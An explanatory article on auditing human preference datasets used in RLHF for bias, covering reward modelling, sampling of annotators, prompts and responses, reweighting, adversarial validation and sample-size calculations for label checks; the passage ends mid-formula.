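# Auditing human feedback datasets for bias: sampling, detection and adversarial tests

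## What does a human feedback dataset record, and when is it biased?

A large language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it a good assistant. Developers therefore train it further on records of human judgement, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, many thousands of times, and the model is trained to give answers like the preferred ones. These records form a human feedback dataset. If people favoured answers for being long, flattering or neatly formatted, the records contain that bias along with their judgements of quality, and training does not separate the two. An audit tries to find out which of these biases the dataset contains and how strong they are.

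Each record is a comparison that consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. The annotator may be a paid worker, a volunteer or a chatbot user who voted.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. On the helpfulness task, workers picked the "more helpful and honest" response. On the red-teaming task, where they tried to provoke the model into misbehaving, they picked the more harmful one, so anyone training a harmless assistant on those records has to reverse the preferences. The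 interface also recorded the strength of each preference. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so the resulting data doesn't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones.

### From choices to scores

A reward model turns such choices into numbers. It reads a prompt x and a response y and gives the response a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

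P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded labels are as probable as it can make them, which means minimising the average of

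−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over all the comparisons. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Another route, direct preference optimisation, does without a separate reward model. It applies the same loss to the language model itself and takes as a response's score how far training has raised its log-probability above that in a frozen earlier copy, times a constant.

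On either route, the training target is whatever the annotators picked. Bai and colleagues tested their helpfulness reward models on held-out comparisons and found that the predicted probabilities closely matched how often annotators chose each response. This is an engineering success, but a reward model that predicts annotators' choices well also reflects their weaknesses.

Seven datasets recur in research on the subject:

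- HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless") is the Anthropic collection, with about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.
- PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, holds the ratings that 1,500 participants from 75 countries gave to responses from 21 language models, on a scale from 1 to 100.
- LMArena votes come from visitors to a public website, formerly Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, who compare answers from two models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a count of more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models.
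- Community Alignment, from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.
- HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, began as ratings of single responses, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) complemented with preferences between responses.
- PluriHarms contains no comparisons at all: Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was.
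- UltraFeedback has no human annotators. A language model, GPT-4, rated the responses, and the comparisons pair a high-rated response with a low-rated one, as Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

### Three draws

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a comparison as three random draws, one after the other:

Pr(x, A, B, label) = Pr(x) × Pr(A, B | x) × Pr(label | x, A, B)

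Each record in a human feedback dataset contains a prompt that someone supplied, two responses from one or more models, and a label from an annotator. Bias can enter through any of the three. Discussions of bias in human feedback mostly concern the labels, and more careful labelling corrects only the bias that enters there.

The prompts in a human feedback dataset depend on who writes them and what they are asked to write about. Before each conversation in PRISM, participants chose whether to talk about anything they liked, something that touched their values, or something controversial. Kirk and colleagues found that this choice significantly changed the topics people raised, and that for some topics, who the participants were also mattered. A reward model trained on many conversations about abortion and religion may learn to reward careful neutrality, even on requests where nobody has tested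 whether people want it. In HH-RLHF, the workers wrote their own prompts, and the researchers' review of their workforce found that roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. Those workers' interests therefore shaped what the dataset covers, regardless of how well they judged the responses.

The sampling of responses is easier to overlook. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that addresses their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that drafts the candidates writes only secular answers, every annotator has to choose between two secular answers, and the labels contain no information about whether they would have preferred a religious one. Hiring better annotators or asking the same ones again would not help, because the annotators made no mistake.

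For this reason, Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature on which the paired responses differ, so annotators could favour it or not. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response they chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and responses, so an auditor can check them before anyone labels the data. PRISM shows why this check matters. The PRISM team instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not affect the ratings. Finding little preference for length in PRISM would therefore tell an auditor little about how the same people judge answers of unrestricted length.

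How well a classifier predicts annotators' choices is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). Given one random comparison in which the annotator picked the first response and another in which the annotator picked the second, the AUC is the probability that the classifier gives the former a higher chance of a "first response" label. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Averaged over the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed, a reward model trained on the labels reached 0.766, and a short list of human-readable features reached 0.672. Neither should be expected to come close to 1, because annotators' choices are noisy.

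Bias can also enter through the labels themselves. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have caught with one click. The interface also affects the labels. Anthropic's eight-point scale for preference strength had no midpoint, so workers had to favor one response, whereas an early version of Chatbot Arena let voters declare a tie, as Lambert notes. Annotators who can't declare a tie may choose between equally good answers by length or layout, since both are visible before reading.

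### Why more votes do not cure a bias

Majority voting can amplify a bias that annotators share. Suppose two responses are equally good, but each annotator independently picks the longer one 60% of the time. If three annotators vote, all three pick the longer response with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two pick it with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The longer response therefore wins 64.8% of the time, and this percentage rises as the panel grows.

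| Annotators per comparison | Longer response wins the majority | Score lead that the Bradley–Terry model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| 11 | about 75% | 1.12 |
| 101 | about 98% | 3.8 |

The standard argument for majority voting is that it reduces the effect of random errors, or noise. If one response is better and each annotator picks it 60% of the time, a majority of eleven annotators will pick it about 75% of the time. Noise averages out as labels are added. A bias is a systematic departure from the judgement that the labels should record, and more labels of the same kind do not remove it. Majority voting amplifies any tendency the annotators share, whether it is a skill or a weakness. Keeping every vote instead of only the winner avoids this amplification, but the rate at which annotators pick the response stays at 60% however many votes are collected.

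The Bradley–Terry model does not correct for this either. According to Sun and colleagues, it assumes that each annotator judges a response by its true value plus a personal bias, and that the difference between the biases for two responses is an independent draw from a logistic distribution centred on zero. Individual annotators can therefore be heavily biased, as long as their biases cancel out. If they share a bias of size c towards the longer response A, the probability of choosing it becomes σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) + c), and the fitted scores absorb c. We cannot tell from the labels whether a lead of 0.41 came from length or merit.

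Some apparently random noise in the labels may be systematic bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels shift with the annotator's state during a session. If tired annotators merely chose more randomly, their errors would average out over more labels, but if tiredness moved them all towards the same kind of answer, more labels from equally tired people would not remove the bias.

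Statistical measures of uncertainty account only for noise. Suppose an auditor examines 100 comparisons between equally good responses, and annotators chose the longer one in 60. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 50% to 70%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. With 1,000 comparisons and the same 60% rate, the interval narrows to between 57% and 63%. Both intervals estimate how often these annotators pick the longer response on comparisons like these, but not how often they should.

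Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. If the true rate is 60% rather than 50%, a test at the conventional 5% significance threshold detects the lean about half the time with 100 comparisons and roughly 80% of the time with 200. A small audit that detects no lean is therefore weak evidence that the dataset has none.

### Who is wrong when annotators disagree?

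The 60% could also come from disagreement among annotators. Perhaps six in ten always want the longer answer, because they like detail, and the other four always want the shorter one. Votes drawn at random from this group would produce the same table, but no annotator would have made a mistake, and "the longer response wins" would describe a majority outvoting a minority. The two situations look identical in a dataset with one label per comparison and no annotator identifiers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preference ambiguity, where several answers are valid for different users, separately from label noise.

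The question of when Malaysia became independent has two defensible answers, as Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Hidden Consensus*: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. The researchers had 20 Malaysians mark responses to 107 locally relevant prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses for each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two different responses each had majority approval. A procedure that keeps only the winning response discards the other acceptable ones. The third response in each set, for example, won for 14 prompts, although a majority had accepted it for 73.

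However, the 79% is weaker evidence of legitimate disagreement than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted each one at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have shown the same pattern. Their written reasons are better evidence, because they appealed to coherent local, practical or cultural considerations. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes less legitimate sources of disagreement. Some annotators answer without having a view, and some take "helpful" to mean informative while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or actionable.

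Before an auditor can call a label wrong, somebody has to decide what it should have been, which is the reference judgement. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that the makers of a dataset should decide in advance whether to ask annotators for their own views (descriptive annotation) or to have them apply one written standard (prescriptive annotation). In their experiment, three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Annotators who gave their personal feeling agreed 73.9% of the time on average, while those with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. When annotators are asked for their own views, a dissenting label records a difference of opinion, and it counts as an error only when they were asked to apply a written standard.

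The third group received the prescriptive question and a short definition of hate speech but no further guidelines, and its annotators agreed only 72.5% of the time. The short definition evidently left them to apply their own views. An instruction to choose the more helpful response probably does the same, in which case users of many feedback datasets treat the labels as answers to one question when the annotators were answering several. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct either, because guidelines can get people to apply a bad belief consistently.

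For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues largely let the workers define "helpful" for themselves. They later found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons, in a sample of some 320. Without a detailed guideline, an auditor can say only that the workers' judgement differed from the researchers', not that it was biased. The auditor can call the workers' choices on the broken links biased, because the instructions set honesty as a standard and those choices fell short of it.

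Expert review works best where experts share a standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes disagreement among experts as normative and rooted in different professional frameworks, so choosing an expert also means choosing a framework. Another option is to compare annotators' ratings with their own stated values. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM, where 1,396 participants had stated how much seven attributes of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. The stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features participants rewarded in their ratings. Written comments were more informative, in that participants who had asked for shorter answers did give length less weight. A mismatch between priorities and ratings might mean that the ratings misrepresent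 what people care about, or that a priority like "helpfulness" is too abstract to settle any particular choice. It is hard to see how the ratings alone could show which explanation is right.

Annotators in the Community Alignment dataset strongly favour lists over paragraphs, although Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them lean the other way. If a developer wants answers that most readers enjoy, the labels correctly record a real preference. If the guidelines say that layout must not count when the content is equal, the same preference is a bias. If the developer wants to suit each reader, the pooled labels are right for most people but wrong for nearly one in five. The number of labels that favour lists is the same in all three cases, so an auditor who has not specified the reference judgement can report how often annotators choose lists but has no grounds for calling it a bias.

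## Were the right people and the right comparisons sampled?

Even if every label in a dataset meets the auditor's chosen reference judgement, the choice of annotators, prompts and responses can still skew the dataset. PRISM and Community Alignment are good examples because both were sampled with unusual care and documented in enough detail to show where the sampling fell short.

### Recruiting the annotators

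The PRISM team recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They wanted participants from many countries and, where possible, samples that resembled a whole population. Prolific could match samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity only in the United Kingdom and the United States, and it needed at least 300 people to do so. *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on the dataset, also describes these as the two countries where such matching was feasible. Elsewhere, the team opened a separate study for each country and capped it at 100 places. Without the caps, a few countries would have dominated the sample, because about two thirds of Prolific's fluent English speakers lived in the US or the UK, and every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa.

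The precautions only partly worked. Kirk and colleagues report that the US and UK studies supplied 727 of the 1,500 participants. About 65% of participants were white, and 47 of the 50 born in the Middle East came from Israel. More than 20 of the 75 countries of birth had only one participant, so an auditor can learn little from the number of countries without knowing how many participants came from each.

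Community Alignment involved two groups of people. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 nationally representative respondents for a survey that preceded the dataset. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators through a data-labelling platform to make the comparisons in the dataset. They built subsets of these annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They avoid calling the subsets representative because they balanced them on fewer traits than the YouGov sample, which they also matched on education and region.

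| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90, by country and education |
| People in the demographically balanced subsets | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

Kirk and colleagues simulated how the size and makeup of a sample affect which language model is chosen. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the US census sample, let each group choose the model it rated highest on average, and looked up how other participants had rated that model. Smaller groups more often chose a worse model, and groups of 100 men chose models that served the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that served the population as a whole better than those chosen by 100 representative participants,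 but served non-white people worse. An auditor who checks only the average over all users would count the all-white sample as an improvement.

Some of the regional differences in PRISM deserve less weight. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, but only 60 participants were born in Asia. The researchers' resampling showed that even with samples of 100 people, chance alone changes the order of the ten best models.

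### Prompts, and the answers people never saw

Kirk and colleagues tested how much annotators' own interests shape the prompts in PRISM. They sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics and checked whether a participant's identity predicted the topic, after controlling for the type of conversation the participant had chosen. About 11% of the effects were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older participants raised elections and travel more often than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. The overall effect was modest, because when the researchers grouped prompts of similar meaning, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would have made them.

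The responses in PRISM vary less than the list of 21 models suggests. In the first turn of a conversation, participants rated answers from up to four different models. In each later turn, they rated two answers from the model they had rated highest. These pairs were more alike in style and content, and their ratings were closer together. PRISM has 8,011 conversations and 27,172 rated turns, so about 70% of the turns compare a model with itself.

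Even answers from different models may all lean the same way. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations. For most of them, they prepared answers at opposite ends of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use to describe how values differ across the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). The YouGov respondents chose among these answers, and in all five countries their choices spread widely over both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In English, almost all the models' scores were both secular and self-expressive, compared with only 41% of people's scores.

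The 41% figure may be somewhat too low. Respondents could also pick a default answer from a Llama model, and the main analysis excludes the cases where they did. In those cases, people may well have been content with what models usually say.

A more direct measure for an auditor is what a set of four candidate answers contains. When the researchers drew four answers independently from one model, the set included at least one that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one that expressed survival values 30% of the time, averaged over the models. If each answer is traditional with probability p, a set of four includes one with probability

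1 − (1 − p)⁴

which equals 15% when p is about 4%. At that rate, and if p were the same for every prompt, an annotator would have to read 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, brought no steady improvement, since more varied wording need not express more varied values.

To fix this, the researchers used negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%.

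To check whether the difference matters for training, they then paired PRISM's prompts with independent answers from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, or negatively correlated answers from one model. A GPT-4o judge labelled each set by a single value, such as tradition, so the labels were consistent apart from the judge's errors. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat the models before fine-tuning at expressing that value little more often than chance, while those trained on the negatively correlated set won around 70–90% of the time. Since the same judge labelled the data and scored the outcome, the experiment doesn't show whether people would like the resulting models. It does show that models can fail to learn even a perfectly consistent preference because the paired answers differ too little on the preferred value.

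In Community Alignment, the opening turn of each conversation offers three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary Llama answer. This helps auditors measure preferences about values, but it also makes such contrasts more common in the dataset than in everyday chatbot use. How often a feature appears in the dataset is therefore a poor guide to how often users would encounter it.

### LMArena

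LMArena's voters find the site themselves and choose their own prompts, so the votes come from people who enjoy comparing chatbots or have a professional reason to. When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to LMArena votes, they found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better than in PRISM, and some small open models did significantly worse. They suggest that the kinds of prompts, the mix of people or the incentives could explain the gap. LMArena's prompts leaned towards coding and other tasks, while PRISM's leaned towards controversy and culture. Because the datasets differ in so many ways, the gap can't be attributed to self-selection alone.

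The site also sampled models unevenly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of the comparisons, about ten times the maximum for models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

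The retirements matter because the Bradley–Terry model uses shared opponents to compare models that were never paired with each other. If a model is retired before the mix of prompts changes, its score reflects the old mix and its successors' scores reflect the new one, but the ranking treats the two mixes as equivalent.

Some companies could also test several unreleased versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard errors above the true value. In practice, versions differ in quality, so part of the top version's lead usually reflects a real difference.

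Most of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They write that the site's organisers committed in December 2024 to sampling models at a consistent rate, but that disparities were still visible afterwards.

When training on these votes, the mix of comparisons matters more than the ranking. A dataset that consists largely of answers from a few companies measures which of those companies' habits people prefer. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on the ArenaHard test set from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard draws its prompts from the same site, so the model had become better at answering the questions Arena's visitors ask in the ways they like, which may or may not help other users.

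Uneven sampling isn't necessarily a mistake. The organisers' published method, which Singh and colleagues want them to return to, deliberately shows some pairs more often to settle the most uncertain rankings first. Analysts can correct for this if they know the sampling rates.

### Reweighting to a target population

The same correction works for people. Suppose 80% of the annotators but only 50% of the users belong to group A, and the rest belong to group B. Annotators in A choose the response with some feature 60% of the time and annotators in B 40% of the time. If everyone labels equally many comparisons, the dataset shows a rate of

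0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

Weighting the groups by their shares among users instead gives

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%

In general, an auditor multiplies each label from group g by q/p, where q is the group's share of the target population and p its share of the labels. Here each label from A counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each label from B 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The apparent lean towards the feature came entirely from who was recruited. (The 50% doesn't mean that people are indifferent, since the two groups still want opposite things.)

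Reweighting reduces precision because the estimate depends more heavily on a few people's labels. A common approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 1,000 labels in the example, that is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640, so the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 640 unweighted labels. The loss grows quickly when auditors divide people by several characteristics at once. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that estimates for small combinations of race, gender and age vary so much that standard fairness measures often flag pure noise. In PRISM, for example, a sample of 300 that mirrored the census would have needed only 0.83 Black women aged 18 to 24.

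Kirk and colleagues dropped participants from overrepresented groups instead of weighting. This reduced the subsets to 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, and the remaining deviations from the census were within about seven percentage points. They point out that the smaller samples are probably less representative in characteristics they did not balance, such as politics or income.

Neither method can represent a group that is absent from the sample. Kirk and colleagues looked for Asian women aged 45 to 54 to fill the gap in their sample but found none, so there were no labels to weight. An auditor can merge the missing group with a neighbouring one, but then has to assume that the two agree.

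Differences within a group are harder to notice. Reweighting assumes that the sampled members of a group choose as the other members would. People over 65 who do paid tasks on Prolific are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age, and giving them extra weight makes their choices count more without adding anyone else's. In the numerical example, suppose that users in group B want the feature only 20% of the time, although the annotators from B chose it 40% of the time. The true rate among users is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, but the reweighted estimate stays at 50%, and the error can't be detected from the dataset alone.

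Differences in prompts can also distort the calculation. If members of A mostly asked for explanations and members of B for quick facts, the gap between 60% and 40% may reflect the questions rather than the people. Community Alignment can be used to check this, because at least ten annotators judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts. Weighting annotators also cannot supply answers that the models never wrote.

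### Testing whether two sources differ

Reweighting requires an auditor to know which groups matter. Often the question is vaguer, such as whether records from a new vendor or batch resemble the old ones. The two-sample classifier test addresses this by training a classifier to predict which source a record came from. If it can do this for records it wasn't trained on, the sources differ. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the core of the procedure, which for feedback data goes as follows.

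1. Take equal numbers of records from the two sources and label each with its source. Remove anything that gives the source away trivially, such as identifiers, timestamps and file formatting.
2. Split the records into two halves and train a classifier on the first half to predict the source. All the records of one annotator belong in the same half, as otherwise the classifier may merely learn to recognise individual people.
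3. Let the classifier predict the source of the records in the second half, and count how often it is right.
4. Compare that accuracy with chance. With 1,000 held-out records, half from each source, guessing gets 500 right on average with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8. Guessing exceeds 500 + 1.645 × 15.8 ≈ 526 only about 5% of the time, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.
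5. If the accuracy is significant, find out which features the classifier relied on, and read the records that it assigned to each source with the most confidence.

The fourth step assumes that the held-out records are independent, but a thousand records from 20 annotators are not. The usual fix is to shuffle the source labels many times, moving each annotator's records as a block, and count how often the shuffled data yields an accuracy at least as high as the real data does. Accuracy is also misleading when the sources differ in size, a problem the AUC avoids. If 80% of the records come from one of two sources, guessing that source every time gives 80% accuracy.

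Machine-learning competitors call the test adversarial validation and use it to check whether their training data resembles the data on which their entries will be scored. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies it to loan records and judges the outcome by the AUC.

Their recipe begins by deleting the original labels, which would be a serious omission in an audit of feedback. Two vendors' workers might judge the same comparisons, with one vendor's workers always choosing the longer answer and the other's always choosing the shorter. A classifier given only the prompts and responses, which are identical, cannot tell the vendors apart and scores 0.5. It needs features that include the choice, such as the length of the chosen response minus the length of the rejected one. It is sensible to run the test first on the prompts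 alone, then on the prompts with both responses in random order, and then with the choices added. If the sources become distinguishable only at the last stage, the annotators are the likely cause.

The same procedure works for any division of the records:

- Between batches or vendors, it may pick up a change in the instructions or in the models that supplied the responses.
- Between periods, it often picks up the news. The PRISM team collected all its conversations between 22 November and 22 December 2023, and the topics include Christmas celebrations and the Israel–Palestine conflict. A classifier would separate them easily from conversations held in June, though nobody's judgement need have changed.
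- Between annotator groups, it shows whether anything in the records depends on the group. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, uses the AUC of such a classifier to check whether a model's decisions rest on different features for different social groups.

This last use requires records of who labelled what. The public version of HH-RLHF doesn't identify its annotators, which rules it out there.

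When a classifier trained to tell two sources apart scores near chance, that is weak evidence that the sources are the same, because another classifier, more records or better features might have separated them. Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways to detect shifts in collections of images, and this kind of classifier was not the most sensitive. The best method took an existing classifier, trained for another purpose, and compared its outputs on the two sets. The source classifier was more useful for describing a shift. Whether the methods would rank the same way on text is an open question.

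### From a difference to a bias

Adversarial validation is different from testing on an adversarial test set, despite the similar names. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell two batches of ordinary records apart. An adversarial test set consists of comparisons built so that a judge who relies on a superficial feature, such as length, gives the wrong answer. The two methods can easily give different results. If all the annotators in two batches favour long answers to the same degree, the classifier finds no difference between the batches, yet a reward model trained on either may fail a test set in which the shorter answer is correct.

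The opposite error is to treat every difference as a fault. Significance depends on the number of records as well as the size of the difference. With 100,000 held-out records, an accuracy of 50.3% is already significant, though the sources are almost indistinguishable. Many large differences are intended. A classifier would separate the French from the Italian records in Community Alignment almost perfectly, because the languages differ. When two vendors choose differently, the test doesn't show which is closer to the reference judgement, or whether both are far from it.

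Rabanser and colleagues propose a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They take the records that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new source, obtain correct labels for them, and measure how often an existing model gets them right. An auditor can adapt this by giving reference judges the comparisons most typical of each vendor, without revealing the vendor or its workers' choices. If the judges agree with both vendors' workers about equally often, the difference probably lies in what the vendors collected. If agreement is clearly lower for one vendor, its labels need a closer look, though its comparisons may have been harder to judge.

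## How many labels must an audit check, and which ones?

Reference judges take time and cost money, so an auditor can usually show them only a small part of a dataset. Suppose the judges check 1,000 of 10,000 labels and find 100 wrong. From these checks alone, the auditor can conclude only that between 1% and 91% of all the labels are wrong, because the other 9,000 could all be right or all be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for such bounds. The much narrower estimate of "about 10%" depends on random selection. In a simple random sample, every record is equally likely to be selected, so the checked labels differ from the rest only by chance, and the auditor can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

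The standard formula for the number of checks is

n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the error rate the auditor expects, d is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Estimating an error rate near 10% to within 2 percentage points therefore takes 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 865 checks. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

The size of the dataset barely affects the number of checks needed unless the sample is a large part of it. In a dataset of N records, the requirement falls from n to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N). That is 464 checks for a batch of 1,000 records and 859 for the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF.

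The expected error rate matters more. If the true rate is 20%, the same margin takes 1,537 checks, and an auditor who planned for 10% gets a wider interval than intended. For preference labels, 10% is probably too low. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with about 37% of the HH-RLHF labels they reviewed, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take roughly 2,240 comparisons.

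Many audits use far smaller samples. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculated the margin of error when an auditor checks 100 labels from a batch of 1,000. If the true error rate is 5%, it is about 4 percentage points, so the auditor can hardly tell an excellent batch from a mediocre one. With 200 checks, the margin is still 2.75 points. The few papers they found that reported an error rate gave no interval, and those that checked only a subset did not justify its size.

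The Wald interval, which most textbooks teach, also works badly when errors are rare. It is the observed error rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of labels checked. If an auditor finds one error in 50 checks, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although an error rate can't be negative. If the auditor finds no errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, although 50 correct labels don't prove that the whole batch is correct.

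Klie and colleagues recommend an exact interval instead. It uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of finding k errors in n checks when a batch of N records contains K errors and nobody checks a record twice:

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. To find the upper limit, the auditor raises K until the probability of finding so few errors drops below 2.5%. With no errors in 50 checks from a batch of 1,000, this happens at K = 70, so the batch could plausibly contain up to 69 errors, or 6.9%. To find the lower limit, the auditor lowers K until the probability of finding so many errors drops below 2.5%. Exact intervals tend to be slightly too wide, so they require a few extra checks, but they contain the true error rate at least as often as the stated confidence level.

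### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A developer who buys labels from a vendor may only need to know whether a batch is good enough to use. Acceptance sampling lets the developer decide this without estimating the error rate. The US military first used it to judge deliveries of equipment, and Klie and colleagues apply it to annotation.

The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then sets α, the probability of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate, and β, the probability of accepting a batch at the unacceptable rate. Suppose the acceptable rate is 2% and the unacceptable rate is 5%, with α = 5% and β = 20%. For a large batch, the auditor can check 226 labels and accept the batch if no more than eight are wrong. A batch with 2% errors passes about 96% of the time, and one with 5% errors passes just under 20% of the time. Estimating a 5% error rate to within 2 percentage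 points would take about 457 checks.

Checking the labels one at a time usually saves more. After each check, the auditor divides the probability of the results so far under the unacceptable error rate by their probability under the acceptable one. In this example, an error multiplies this ratio by 5%/2% = 2.5, and a correct label multiplies it by 95%/98% ≈ 0.97. The auditor rejects the batch when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 16 and accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) ≈ 0.21. The auditor would therefore accept a batch with no errors in the first 51 checks and reject one with four errors in the first 32.

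If the true error rate lies between the two thresholds, the ratio can go many checks without reaching a stopping point, so Klie and colleagues cap the number of checks at the size of the single-sample plan. They calculate savings of up to about half the checks compared with estimating the error rate. They also simulated audits of a set of film reviews in which about 2% of the labels were wrong, with stricter thresholds of 1% and 3%. Checking labels one by one took 462 checks on average, a single sample took 682, and a confidence interval took at least 992. With the more relaxed thresholds, however, the single sample needed 305 checks, more than the 260 needed by the smaller of the two interval designs.

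The share of accepted batches that are bad depends partly on how many bad batches the vendor delivers, so it is not the same as β. If every batch delivered has 5% errors, every accepted batch is bad, even when β is small.

Thresholds are harder to choose for preferences. A 5% limit makes sense for film reviews, because careful readers nearly always agree whether a review is positive. If two careful reviewers disagree on a quarter of the comparisons, no vendor can satisfy both of them 95% of the time. An auditor would first have to measure how often the reference judges agree, and then set the thresholds accordingly.

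### Why a bias takes more labels to detect

An error rate doesn't reveal whether the errors favour anything. If 10% of labels are wrong but half of those errors favour the longer response and half the shorter one, they produce no lean towards length. To look for a lean, an auditor uses discordant pairs, comparisons in which exactly one response has the feature in question, and counts how often annotators chose that response. If the feature made no difference and nothing else favoured either side, they would choose it 50% of the time. The number of discordant pairs needed to detect a true rate of p is approximately

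n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

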